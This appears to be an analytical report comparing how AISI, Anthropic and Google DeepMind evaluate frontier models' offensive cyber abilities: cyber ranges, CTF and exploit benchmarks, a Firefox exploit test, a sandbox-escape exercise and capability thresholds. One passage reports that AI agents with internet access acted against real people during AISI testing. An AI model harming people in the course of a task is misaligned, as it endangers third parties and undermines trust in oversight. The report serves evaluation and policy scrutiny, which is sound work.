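| Month in 2026 | Model | The Last Ones completed | Target that AISI named |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | "small, undefended enterprise networks" |
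| July | Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 10 | "small enterprise networks with weak security" |

The May phrase describes what the ranges test and is not a judgement about the model. All three phrases apply to an attacker who already has access.

The success rate more than doubled between April and July, but AISI barely changed the class of target it said the score supported. That was right, because finishing the same undefended network 8 times out of 10 shows only that the model has become more reliable at attacking undefended networks. Even 10 out of 10 would not show whether it could attack a defended one.

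Some of the rise may also be luck. If the two Mythos Preview checkpoints were equally good and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded in total, the newer one would get six or more of those successes about 18% of the time. By the same calculation, the gap between 3 and 8 would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

The wording is less precise than the table might suggest. AISI called essentially the same kind of network "weakly defended" in April and "undefended" in May, and has published no scale that separates the two. This barely matters for The Last Ones, because readers can look up which defences the range lacks, but it would matter more to someone who had only the adjective.

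By July, The Last Ones was also becoming less useful for distinguishing strong models. AISI judged Opus 5, Mythos Preview and a later model, Mythos 5, to be similarly capable of attacking weakly secured networks. Anthropic concluded from its own tests, which the next section covers, that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5. Both could be right, since models of different strength can look similar on a range that they can all usually finish. In April, AISI had predicted that ranges without defences would soon stop separating the most capable models, and said that it would build ranges with monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

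### What happened when AISI added defences

The July findings include a range called Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but has some basic protection. Every machine runs antivirus software. AISI disabled the older network protocols that intruders often abuse, and the machines sign their traffic cryptographically so that nobody can alter it in transit.

No model had solved Doing Life by July. Opus 5's best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than the best attempts by Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On average, though, Opus 5 completed fewer steps than either model.

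This is about as close as AISI came to measuring the realism discount directly, and the size of the discount depends on the measure. Basic defences cut Opus 5's rate of completed attacks from 80% to zero, but its best attempt still got through 22 of 23 steps. The completion rate seems the better measure for an attacker who needs the final step, for instance to take the data. But an intruder who has got through 22 steps can probably do a lot of damage in other ways, so a company would be unwise to feel safe because no attack was completed.

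Doing Life has 23 steps and The Last Ones has 32, so the ranges differ in more than their defences, which makes their results harder to compare. In the findings that Anthropic printed, AISI also doesn't say how many attempts the models had at Doing Life.

AISI counted the result as further evidence that models can follow an attack path planted by the builders, unaided, in a small network with only "baseline security hardening" and no active defenders. This slightly overstates the result, since no model had completed the path. AISI limited its main judgement to targets with "weak security", which fits the evidence better.

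AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from a much harder range. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders deliberately planted no route to the goal, so any model that succeeds has to find its own.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Three separately administered Windows environments handle corporate work, management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive tasks, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection runs automatically. The agent starts with a machine on the network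 but no login credentials. It is told to recover the hashed (scrambled) password of the chief administrator account in the research environment and gets no hints.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts the lower end of the 95% interval for its success rate at about 76%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's successes took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429.

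The same network completely stopped one model but did not stop its successors, so no fixed percentage discount could describe both cases. An evaluator who had concluded from Sol's results that a hardened network removes nearly all of a model's offensive ability would have been badly wrong about the next release. AISI itself wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

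A mistake in the range may explain part of that surprise. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI acknowledges that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise", and it plans to test starts from inside and outside the network separately in the next version.

Other gaps made the network easier to attack than it might have been. AISI had to switch off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes it harder to steal login secrets from a machine's memory, because it didn't work well with the simulation software. The machines' patches dated from before September 2026. The network had no cloud identity services, which most organisations now use, and none of the clutter that real staff leave behind.

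Most importantly, Zero Energy had no security team and no human or AI responder who could cut the intruder off. A median run of 15 hours gives a competent team a long time to notice something odd, though the extra time would help less at a company where nobody reads alerts overnight. AISI's results therefore show what happened when it added automated defences and removed the planted route, but not how an active defender would change the success rate, which is the biggest omission that AISI named in April.

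The NCSC took the same view. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results are not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. For organisations with less secure networks, the test could be harder than reality, contrary to the usual assumption, at least in terms of the network's technical controls.

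AISI has also tested models on a more realistic target. In a two-week exercise, its staff used frontier models to look for configuration errors in a staging copy of AISI's own cloud platform. They found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This shows that models can find flaws in a system that professionals maintain and defend. But the exercise didn't measure how often an attack would succeed, and finding a flaw with the owner's help is much easier than exploiting it while the owner tries to stop you.

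More realistic tests can also be dangerous. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents with internet access acted against real people in July, and that it resumed most testing around 1 October. AISI ran Zero Energy offline.

### A wider class, but only in simulation

After Zero Energy, AISI widened the class of target it named, saying that both Astra models can autonomously compromise "a simulated, hardened enterprise network with no known attack path".

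In December, AISI replaced "weakly defended" with "hardened", which is a large change, and added the word "simulated". It accepted that the models can beat harder defences, but it limited the claim to simulations, whereas in April it had used a simulation result to support a claim about real, weakly defended enterprise systems.

That seems right given the router problem and the missing security team, but a reader who compares only "weakly defended" with "hardened" will overestimate how much the judgement changed. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Irregular and AISI don't necessarily disagree, because they tested GPT-6 Astra on different systems and may mean different things by "hardened".

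### Who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold

In these statements, AISI describes what a model did and what kind of network the result applies to. The developer decides whether the model has reached a capability threshold in its own framework, and what safeguards should follow. AISI said in its May post that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach a particular capability threshold, or how well the models' abilities carry over to defended, real-world systems.

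In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic printed AISI's findings in full, including their limits, but explained its choice of safeguards by comparing Opus 5 with its own earlier models. Opus 5 was stronger than Opus 4.8 and in some cases approached Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it protections similar to those on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic didn't say whether it would have chosen different protections if AISI had named a different class of target.

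In September, OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level, three months before AISI published the Zero Energy results. Part of that level concerns new attack strategies against hardened targets. Zero Energy comes unusually close to testing that part, since the models got one objective and had to devise their own way to achieve it.

CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, presents the models' behaviour on the range as support for OpenAI's verdict, but doesn't make clear whether AISI drew that connection. Under the December wording, OpenAI could reasonably cite Zero Energy as evidence of Critical capability, but another company with the same threshold could reply that the only hardened target in the test was simulated and had no defenders.

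## Anthropic's Claude system cards: judging cyber capability as the tests saturate

AISI leaves developers to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but it still has to decide who may use each Claude model and which requests the model should refuse. It justifies these decisions in its system cards.

### A policy without a cyber threshold

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks worked much like OpenAI's. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold but stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), were in place.

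In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that the policy had no formal cyber threshold at any safety level. So the "Cyber Operations" entry that the Frontier Model Forum recorded that month described a worrying capability, but reaching it would not have triggered any particular safeguard.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and rewrote the framework. Its four capability thresholds cover help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new kinds, opportunities for AI systems to commit serious sabotage, and automated research and development. None covers cyberattacks. None of the revisions described on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026), up to version 3.3 from May, adds a cyber threshold.

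No cyber score triggers a safeguard either. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to tests fixed in advance, because such tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. It still kept pass marks for some tests. In the Opus 4.6 card, for example, a model passes a set of 45 hard programming tasks by solving more than half. The card gives a description, a rationale and a result for the cyber tests, but no pass mark.

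At OpenAI, a realism discount can affect whether the company says a model has reached High. Anthropic makes no such finding, so the discount can only influence its case-by-case decisions. This lets Anthropic act early if something worries it, but if it decides to do nothing, outsiders can't point to a cyber threshold that it ignored.

### Opus 4.6 and the meaning of "saturated"

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 mainly on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts.

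| Type of challenge | Solved by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Web applications | 13 of 13 |
| Cryptography | 16 of 18 |
| Breaking into software on a remote server ("pwn") | 5 of 7 |
| Reverse engineering | 6 of 6 |
| Networks of several machines | 5 of 5 |

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its current cyber evaluations. That is a fair description of Cybench, a public set of CTF challenges on which the model succeeded in 93% of single attempts, but not of CyberGym, where it scored 66%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym two months later, so the benchmark could still separate strong models. Opus 4.6 also failed four of the challenges in the table even with 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic says it failed many of the hardest tasks.

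Perhaps Anthropic meant that the tests no longer covered the abilities it cared about. It says internal testing showed signs of skills it had expected to appear later. That would be a different problem from saturation, which evaluators can address with harder versions of the same tests. Harder versions won't help if the tests measure the wrong skills.

Anthropic's reasoning about realism also varies within the card. It says that real systems usually run more complex software than the remote-server challenges, update quickly and resist repeated intrusion attempts. Consistent success on them is therefore probably a minimum requirement for helping with real operations, so the challenges are useful for ruling out capability. OpenAI reasoned the same way when it called passing its tests necessary but not sufficient.

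On the network challenges, Anthropic makes almost the opposite argument. It says they mirror real networks, "making any success significant", and treats them as key indicators of catastrophic risk. Yet it rates none of them above medium difficulty, which on its scale means up to four hours of work for an expert. The AISI range that Mythos Preview later completed would take an expert about 20 hours. (The card describes four network challenges but reports five solved out of five.)

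If any success on these challenges is significant, solving all of them should matter a great deal, but Anthropic doesn't mention that result in its verdict. The card describes two scenarios of concern: unsophisticated criminals scaling up attacks on poorly protected targets, and poorly resourced states operating like the best-equipped hacking groups. In the verdict, Anthropic says only that Opus 4.6 has meaningfully better cyber abilities, which may help both attackers and defenders, and not whether the model makes either scenario feasible.

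Anthropic responded to the results by adding probes, fast classifiers that detect misuse, and said it might block malicious traffic in real time. These precautions are sensible, but the card doesn't explain why this level of precaution was right.

### The complaint that the published evidence is weak

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had made a similar complaint about the card for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. He largely accepted Anthropic's verdicts and thought the model was very likely below the relevant cyber thresholds. But he said he would have been much less sure if he had seen only the card.

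His confidence depended instead on his assumption that Opus 4.5 was a fairly continuous step from earlier models, and on outside evidence such as the testing organisation METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. On cyber, he objected that the tests were mostly saturated and that Anthropic neither gave a threshold nor argued for its conclusion that the model posed no catastrophic risk.

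He wanted Anthropic to set a threshold or explain the basis for its judgement, but would also have accepted an open admission that the company was guessing. He thought Anthropic was partly to blame for the problem, but that the problem was also hard and Anthropic was probably still evaluating capabilities better than other companies.

This seems right to me as a description of the Opus 4.6 card too, with one improvement.

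Anthropic now states that no cyber threshold exists and that its benchmarks can't track further progress, but it still doesn't connect their results to the scenarios it worries about.

Later changes to the policy may not help much. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and version 3.2 lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request such reviews. But the reports only have to cover the policy's threat models, so Anthropic could comply without publishing better evidence on cyber capability.

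### Mythos Preview: real software in place of puzzles

Assuming that a new model would be much like earlier ones became riskier in April 2026, when Anthropic called Mythos Preview a "step-change" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic limited access to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies and open-source developers use the model to secure their software. *Overview*, an outside summary of the card, notes that Anthropic did this because of the model's cyber capabilities, not because its policy required it. OpenAI had responded much more mildly to GPT-5.3-Codex, even though OpenAI had a cyber threshold and Anthropic didn't.

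Anthropic ran 35 of the Cybench challenges, and Mythos Preview solved every one in all ten attempts. According to *Section 3*, a companion page to *Overview*, the card's chart also shows Opus 4.6 at 100% after Anthropic corrected grading errors. A test on which both models get full marks can't show a step-change between them. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator thezvi skipped the card's cyber chapter because its test results could be approximated with "yes". He believed Anthropic's claims mainly because it had publicly demonstrated many bugs and large technology firms were cooperating with it.

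Anthropic said it was considering whether to keep reporting CTF results. It believes CyberGym and work on real code better reflect what a model can do.

CyberGym also has problems. It gives the model a description of a known flaw in real open-source software and asks for an input that triggers it. According to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The instructions also don't make clear that crashing the program through a different flaw counts as a failure. Anthropic has reported that frontier models cause some crash more than 95% of the time. An attacker would be satisfied with any useful flaw, so this scoring rule may understate what models can do.

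The comparison between models is also unstable. The Mythos Preview card lists Opus 4.6 at 67%, 16 points behind Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that a later card raised Opus 4.6's score to 74%. That would cut the lead to 9 points, unless Mythos Preview would also score higher on a rerun.

### What the Firefox test left out

Anthropic's most striking result comes from a test based on Mozilla's Firefox 147 browser. Anthropic had worked with Mozilla to find and fix vulnerabilities in it. At the time, Opus 4.6 wrote working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. After Mozilla released the fixes in Firefox 148, Anthropic turned the task into an evaluation.

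The model gets 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had already found, with examples of each. It has to work out which crashes reveal a flaw it can exploit, choose one, and use it to copy a secret file to another directory. This requires arbitrary code execution, the ability to make the machine run any instructions the attacker chooses. Each run starts from one crash category, but the model can move on to others. Anthropic ran five attempts per category, or 250 in total, and gave half credit for a controlled crash and full credit for code execution.

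The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, inside a program that imitated one of the browser's content processes. In the real browser, a sandbox restricts what that process can do to the rest of the computer, so an attacker who takes over the process usually needs a second flaw to escape. Anthropic left out the sandbox and the browser's other defences, so the model had to break through only one layer.

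The model also didn't have to search for flaws, because it received the crashes at the start. It didn't have to persuade anyone to visit a malicious page, and it attacked a version that Mozilla had already replaced. *Overview* calls the test a "zero-day exploitation benchmark", but this is wrong because Mozilla knew about the flaws and had fixed them.

Anthropic clearly describes the missing browser sandbox, but doesn't estimate how much to discount the score because of it. The card's closest evidence comes from an outside tester, which placed Mythos Preview in a properly configured sandbox with modern patches. The model found no new way to escape. This was only one exercise, and a sandbox around an AI agent differs from one inside a browser, but the result suggests that the discount could be large.

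### Two bugs behind almost every success

Anthropic noticed that almost every successful run used the same two bugs, regardless of which crash category it started from, and then repeated the test without crashes from those bugs. The percentages below are *Section 3*'s readings of the card's charts.

| Model and result | All bugs included | Two most-exploited bugs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, partial or full control | 4.4% | 12.0% |
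| Claude Opus 4.6, partial or full control | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview, partial or full control | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Mythos Preview, full code execution | 72.4% | 4.4% |

The card's text doesn't repeat these numbers, but it does confirm that two bugs account for nearly all the successes and that Sonnet 4.6 did better without them. Every percentage also corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 250, which is mild evidence that the readings are accurate.

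On these figures, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 181 runs with the two bugs and in 11 without them. It gained at least partial control about equally often, in 210 runs with the bugs and 213 without. Without the bugs it relied on most, the model could still crash the program in a controlled way but could rarely turn the crash into a working attack.

The apparent size of the fall depends on the scoring. The share of runs with any control rises by about one percentage point, while the share with full code execution falls by 68 percentage points. If partial control earns half a point, as in Anthropic's grading, the average score falls from about 78% to 45%. In its commentary on the second version, Anthropic correctly says that Mythos Preview still outperforms earlier models, but doesn't discuss the fall in full code execution.

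The headline score therefore rests on much less evidence than 250 runs would suggest, because most of the runs tested whether the model could recognise and exploit the same two bugs. The model does this reliably, but the runs don't measure how it would do against a browser whose remaining bugs are harder to exploit.

The headline figure is defensible because real attackers also look for the easiest way in, so removing the most exploitable bugs doesn't automatically make a test more realistic. Choosing well among 50 categories of crash is a useful skill for an attacker, and Mythos Preview clearly has it. The higher figure is relevant to software that still contains a very exploitable flaw, and the lower one to software whose owners have fixed the worst flaws.

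Even a 4.4% success rate could be enough for a patient attacker. Exploit writers can work on their own copy of a program, where failed attempts cost money but don't alert anyone. If runs are independent, an attacker who makes 50 of them has about an 89% chance of getting at least one working exploit. The low rate is less reassuring here than in an attack on a monitored network. But the test left out the browser's sandbox, so a working exploit would still defeat only the first layer of the browser's defences.

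Anthropic says Mythos Preview used four different bugs to achieve code execution, so at least two usable ones remained in the harder version. But the card includes no human baseline, so readers can't tell whether 11 successes in 250 attempts would be poor or impressive for an expert working under the same conditions.

### How Epoch AI's comparison bears on the claim

Anthropic claims a step-change in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Epoch AI examined the two separately and found much better evidence for a step-change in exploitation.

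Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap slightly, but Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

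Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI thinks they thought so partly because testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly because the first comparisons relied on nearly saturated benchmarks, which could hide a large difference.

Anthropic removed protections from the Firefox test, so it is unclear whether the jump would also appear on better-defended software. Two of the benchmarks that account for much of Epoch AI's result differ in how well defended their targets are.

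| Benchmark | Real flaws the model must exploit | Standard protections |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 898, in Chrome's V8 JavaScript engine, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs | Switched off |
| ExploitBench | 41, in V8 | Switched on |

Mythos Preview improved a lot on both, so switching off protections can't explain the whole advance. But a model can get full marks on ExploitBench by running code inside the browser's sandbox, so it doesn't test sandbox escapes either.

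Epoch AI adjusts some scores, but not for realism. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws allow code execution, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. This corrects for impossible tasks and raises the models' results. The index doesn't lower scores on tests that have no defenders. That's fine for comparing models, but a score seven months ahead of trend doesn't measure what a model could do to a hardened target.

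The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Partner companies disclosed many more flaws after Mythos Preview arrived, but Project Glasswing also gave those companies up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited networking tool, used Mythos Preview, it found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than earlier tools had.

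Epoch AI suspects the model's practical advantage in this area is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Epoch AI rejects the idea that the capabilities are just hype. Its analysis supports Anthropic's claim about exploitation but leaves the claim about discovery unsettled. The analysis isn't fully independent, because some of the scores in the index come from Anthropic.

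### Ranking models instead of discounting scores

By July, Anthropic had changed its tests and how it argued from them. The card for Claude Opus 5 reports five in-house evaluations: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Firefox 147, Irregular's CyScenarioBench, and OSS-Fuzz, which involves finding vulnerabilities in open-source software. Cybench and CyberGym are not among them.

Anthropic ranked Opus 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. It says the model got better at identifying vulnerabilities but was far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The difference affected the safeguards. Anthropic let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which defenders often need to do, but kept blocking searches of compiled programs, which attackers do more often.

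Ranking models avoids much of the realism problem. If two models take the same unrealistic tests, both scores are probably inflated, but the comparison may still be sound. An evaluator doesn't need to know how much to discount the scores to conclude that one model is weaker.

But rankings can change with the test. Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.6 in the original Firefox evaluation, but Sonnet 4.6 came out ahead once Anthropic removed the two best bugs. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had been wasting effort on those bugs, which it could recognise but not exploit. Chance might explain its lead in the second version, but the example shows why five different benchmarks are a better basis for ranking models than one.

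Anthropic has not treated realism consistently across these cards. In February it argued that passing some puzzles was only a minimum requirement because real systems are harder, yet it treated medium-difficulty network puzzles as close to real operations. In April it preferred real software, but removed important defences from its main example and did not say how much this mattered. It also said that Mythos Preview's failure to complete an outside tester's industrial range put a bound on how much the model had improved. AISI had declined to draw that kind of conclusion from the model's failure on Cooling Tower.

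The July ranking is easier to defend, but it depends on judging the models at the top soundly. Anthropic says in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that they have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it has released. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the reported tests, including Firefox 147. Anthropic could justify Opus 5's safeguards by comparing it with a stronger model it had already assessed, but it has no stronger Claude model than Mythos 5.1. To judge whether Mythos 5.1's safeguards are sufficient, it needs to estimate what the model could do to a defended system.

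## Google DeepMind's Gemini reports: alert thresholds and tests chosen from recorded attacks

Google DeepMind has published a method that uses records of past attacks to estimate how much a model would help an attacker. It also sets an alert threshold below its capability threshold, so that it can respond before a model becomes dangerous. The attack records helped Google decide which skills to test, but they don't show how much a model with a given test score would help an attacker.

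### From recorded attacks to fifty challenges

The method comes from *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the main danger is a fall in the cost of attacks. Finding a zero-day can take specialists months, which puts it out of reach of most criminals. If a model does much of that work cheaply, more people can afford the attack. The paper compares this to inflation, which economists track by pricing a representative basket of goods. Its basket contains typical cyberattacks.

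The researchers chose attack types for the basket using more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, along with incident databases and expert advice. They picked types that are common, do serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. The researchers report seven types but list only six: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input fields) and zero-day attacks.

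The researchers then looked for bottlenecks, the phases of an attack that require the most time, labour or expertise. To check their list, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to assess 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, with one or two experts per attack. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a median-skilled Google specialist would need for each phase without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's cost.

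| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target | 19% | 7 of 13 |
| Weaponization | Builds the malware or exploit | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8% | 4 of 13 |
| Exploitation | Uses the flaw to break in | 10% | 4 of 13 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 of 13 |
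| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 6% | 3 of 13 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 18% | 5 of 13 |

The dollar figures behind the table are fragile. Including SolarWinds raises the average cost of the last phase from $16,500 to $525,000. The finding that weaponization and reconnaissance are common bottlenecks looks more robust because it doesn't depend on one attack.

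Outside organisations then helped write 50 capture-the-flag challenges, each aimed at one or more bottlenecks. Some involve a single vulnerable service, some require the model to evade monitoring software, and some simulate a small network. The challenges are new, which guards against contamination, but 18 of the 50 are variants of the other 32.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, which is now several generations old. It solved 12 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 6 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and none of the 12 hard. It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16%. They concluded that the model "still lacks the skills necessary for real-world operations", and so could neither carry out an end-to-end attack nor significantly help with a high-impact one.

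The results support the first half of that conclusion fairly well, although a limit of 30 commands per attempt may have held the model back. The second half needs more evidence because the model worked alone in the tests, and a person could choose to use it only for the parts it does well. The paper says current models let attackers work faster and at greater scale, but it evidently doesn't count this as significant help.

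### What the attack data calibrates

The attack data gives Google better grounds for choosing its tests than most developers have published. OpenAI also chose which skills to test by studying past incidents, but its GPT-5.3-Codex card doesn't name those incidents. Google names its 13 attacks, so outsiders can object if one is missing. The analysis also drew attention to skills that other evaluations had neglected, such as avoiding detection and maintaining access to a network.

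But the 12,000 records are of attempts, and the examples in the paper are mostly requests for help with tasks such as researching known vulnerabilities, writing scripts and making fraudulent emails more persuasive. The examples don't show how often the answers helped anyone get into a network, so nobody can use them to work out what a 16% success rate on the challenges means in real attacks. They probably also underrepresent what newer models make possible, since attackers had little reason to keep asking for things that the models of the time did badly.

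Rodriguez and colleagues propose a conversion, which they call a "cost differential score". An evaluator would measure how much more quickly or reliably an attacker completes each phase with the model's help, or how much less expertise they need. The evaluator would then combine these measurements, giving more weight to the most common or most critical attacks. The paper doesn't calculate this score for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

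The cost shares in the table are some of the inputs to the calculation. If a model did all the reconnaissance and weaponization for free, the average attack would cost about 55% less, and an attacker could mount slightly more than two attacks for the former price of one. If the model only halved the cost of those two phases, the saving would be about 28%.

The amount of effort a model would save an attacker is still unknown, and it can't be calculated from a solve rate. A model that solves a hard challenge once in a hundred attempts might save an expert weeks, or might waste the expert's time on the other ninety-nine. Even if Google knew the effort saved, it would have to estimate how many more attacks would happen as a result and how much harm they would do, because its capability threshold is about added harm.

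One advantage of the experts' estimates over a benchmark is that they concern attacks on real organisations. But the experts estimated what it would cost a person to repeat those attacks, most of which took place before 2020. Their estimates don't measure how a model would fare against a network that someone is defending today.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) takes the same approach. It says the tests are meant to show how much a model would reduce attackers' costs on average, and that experts estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. Google used this work to interpret the test results, but gives no figure for how much Gemini 3 Pro would reduce the cost of an attack. Translating solve rates into cost reductions therefore still depends on expert judgement.

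### An alarm below the capability threshold

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The cyber one, Cyber Uplift Level 1, concerns the harm a model adds by helping attackers.

In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind planned to run "early warning evaluations" with a pass mark called the alert threshold. A model that reaches this mark may reach the capability threshold before the next round of tests. Like OpenAI's indicative thresholds, the alert threshold prompts a closer look but doesn't settle whether the model has the capability.

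Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were the first models to reach the cyber alert threshold. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google says it "confirmed" that they had not reached the capability threshold, but doesn't repeat its reasons.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges, two of them through shortcuts that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both the intended way, and counted them as solved. This was the cautious choice, but it probably didn't affect the alert, because the model solved nine without shortcuts and the Gemini 2.5 models had reached the alert threshold with six.

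The rise from none to six to eleven partly reflects changes in how Google ran the tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash could issue 30 shell commands per attempt, while the later agent could also run Python scripts and search the web. By the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google made 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

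That range matters because a model that succeeds in 2% of independent attempts has an 18% chance of solving a challenge at least once in 10 attempts, and a 98% chance in 200. A score of 11 out of 12 could therefore come from a model that solves these tasks reliably or from one that solves them only occasionally. The reliable model would be much more useful to an attacker and would reduce the cost of an attack far more.

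### Why eleven out of twelve was not enough

Google nevertheless concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the capability threshold, mainly because the model completed none of the 13 challenges in a new set that Google calls v2. Each challenge simulates a whole attack in several stages. A model might have to scout a system, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and exploit a second flaw. Google's cybersecurity experts reviewed the results before the company reached its conclusion.

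The verdict rests on harder tasks and expert judgement. Google ran a more realistic test and relied on that result rather than applying a realism discount to the 11 out of 12. This is better than guessing at a discount. AISI similarly decided to build ranges with stronger defences once models were finishing the undefended ones.

The result is also reasonably strong evidence, even though Google called it preliminary. If Gemini 3 Pro had a one-in-five chance of solving each challenge, it would fail all 13 only about 5% of the time. However, Google doesn't say how far the model got on each one. It could have stopped one step short of a solution, as Opus 5 did in its best attempt on AISI's Doing Life range, or failed to get past the first step.

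A more serious problem is that v2 measures whether the model can complete an attack alone, while the capability threshold is about how much the model helps someone else.

A model could be useful to an attacker and still score zero on challenges that require a complete attack. A hypothetical model that completes each stage of a four-stage attack a quarter of the time would finish the whole attack in one attempt out of 256 on average. With ten independent attempts at each of 13 such challenges, it would have about a 60% chance of solving none of them. But a person who ran it one stage at a time, and repeated only the stages that failed, would get through the attack in 16 tries on average.

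(With 200 attempts per challenge, this hypothetical model would almost certainly solve at least one. The number of attempts therefore affects how reassuring the zero is, as well as how alarming the eleven is.)

According to Google, AI would reduce the resources an attacker needs by fully or partly automating key skills, which makes the result harder to interpret. The older challenges test those skills one at a time, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard ones. By Google's reasoning, that score seems at least as relevant to the capability threshold as the 0 out of 13.

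Google may still have been right about the model. An attacker who needs an expert to connect the stages still has to pay the expert, and solving a task once in many attempts may not save much of the expert's time. The outside testers' findings also suggest a modest benefit. Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks, such as basic reverse engineering, but did worse on hard ones. However, Google didn't publish a cost estimate to support this argument, even though it had studied the cost of real attacks in detail.

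Google had better evidence of this kind for biology. The same report cites preliminary results from a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work, some with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some with only the internet. Google considered the trial because test scores are often very uncertain proxies for actual harm. That is equally true of cyber scores, but the report's cyber section contains no such trial, even though both thresholds are about how much a model helps a person.

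Google says it also allows a safety margin for the limits of its threat modelling and tests. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (Critical Capability Level) and adds safeguards. This margin makes a "not reached" verdict harder to justify, which is the opposite effect of a realism discount. Google doesn't say how large the margin is, so readers can't tell how close Gemini 3 Pro came to the label.

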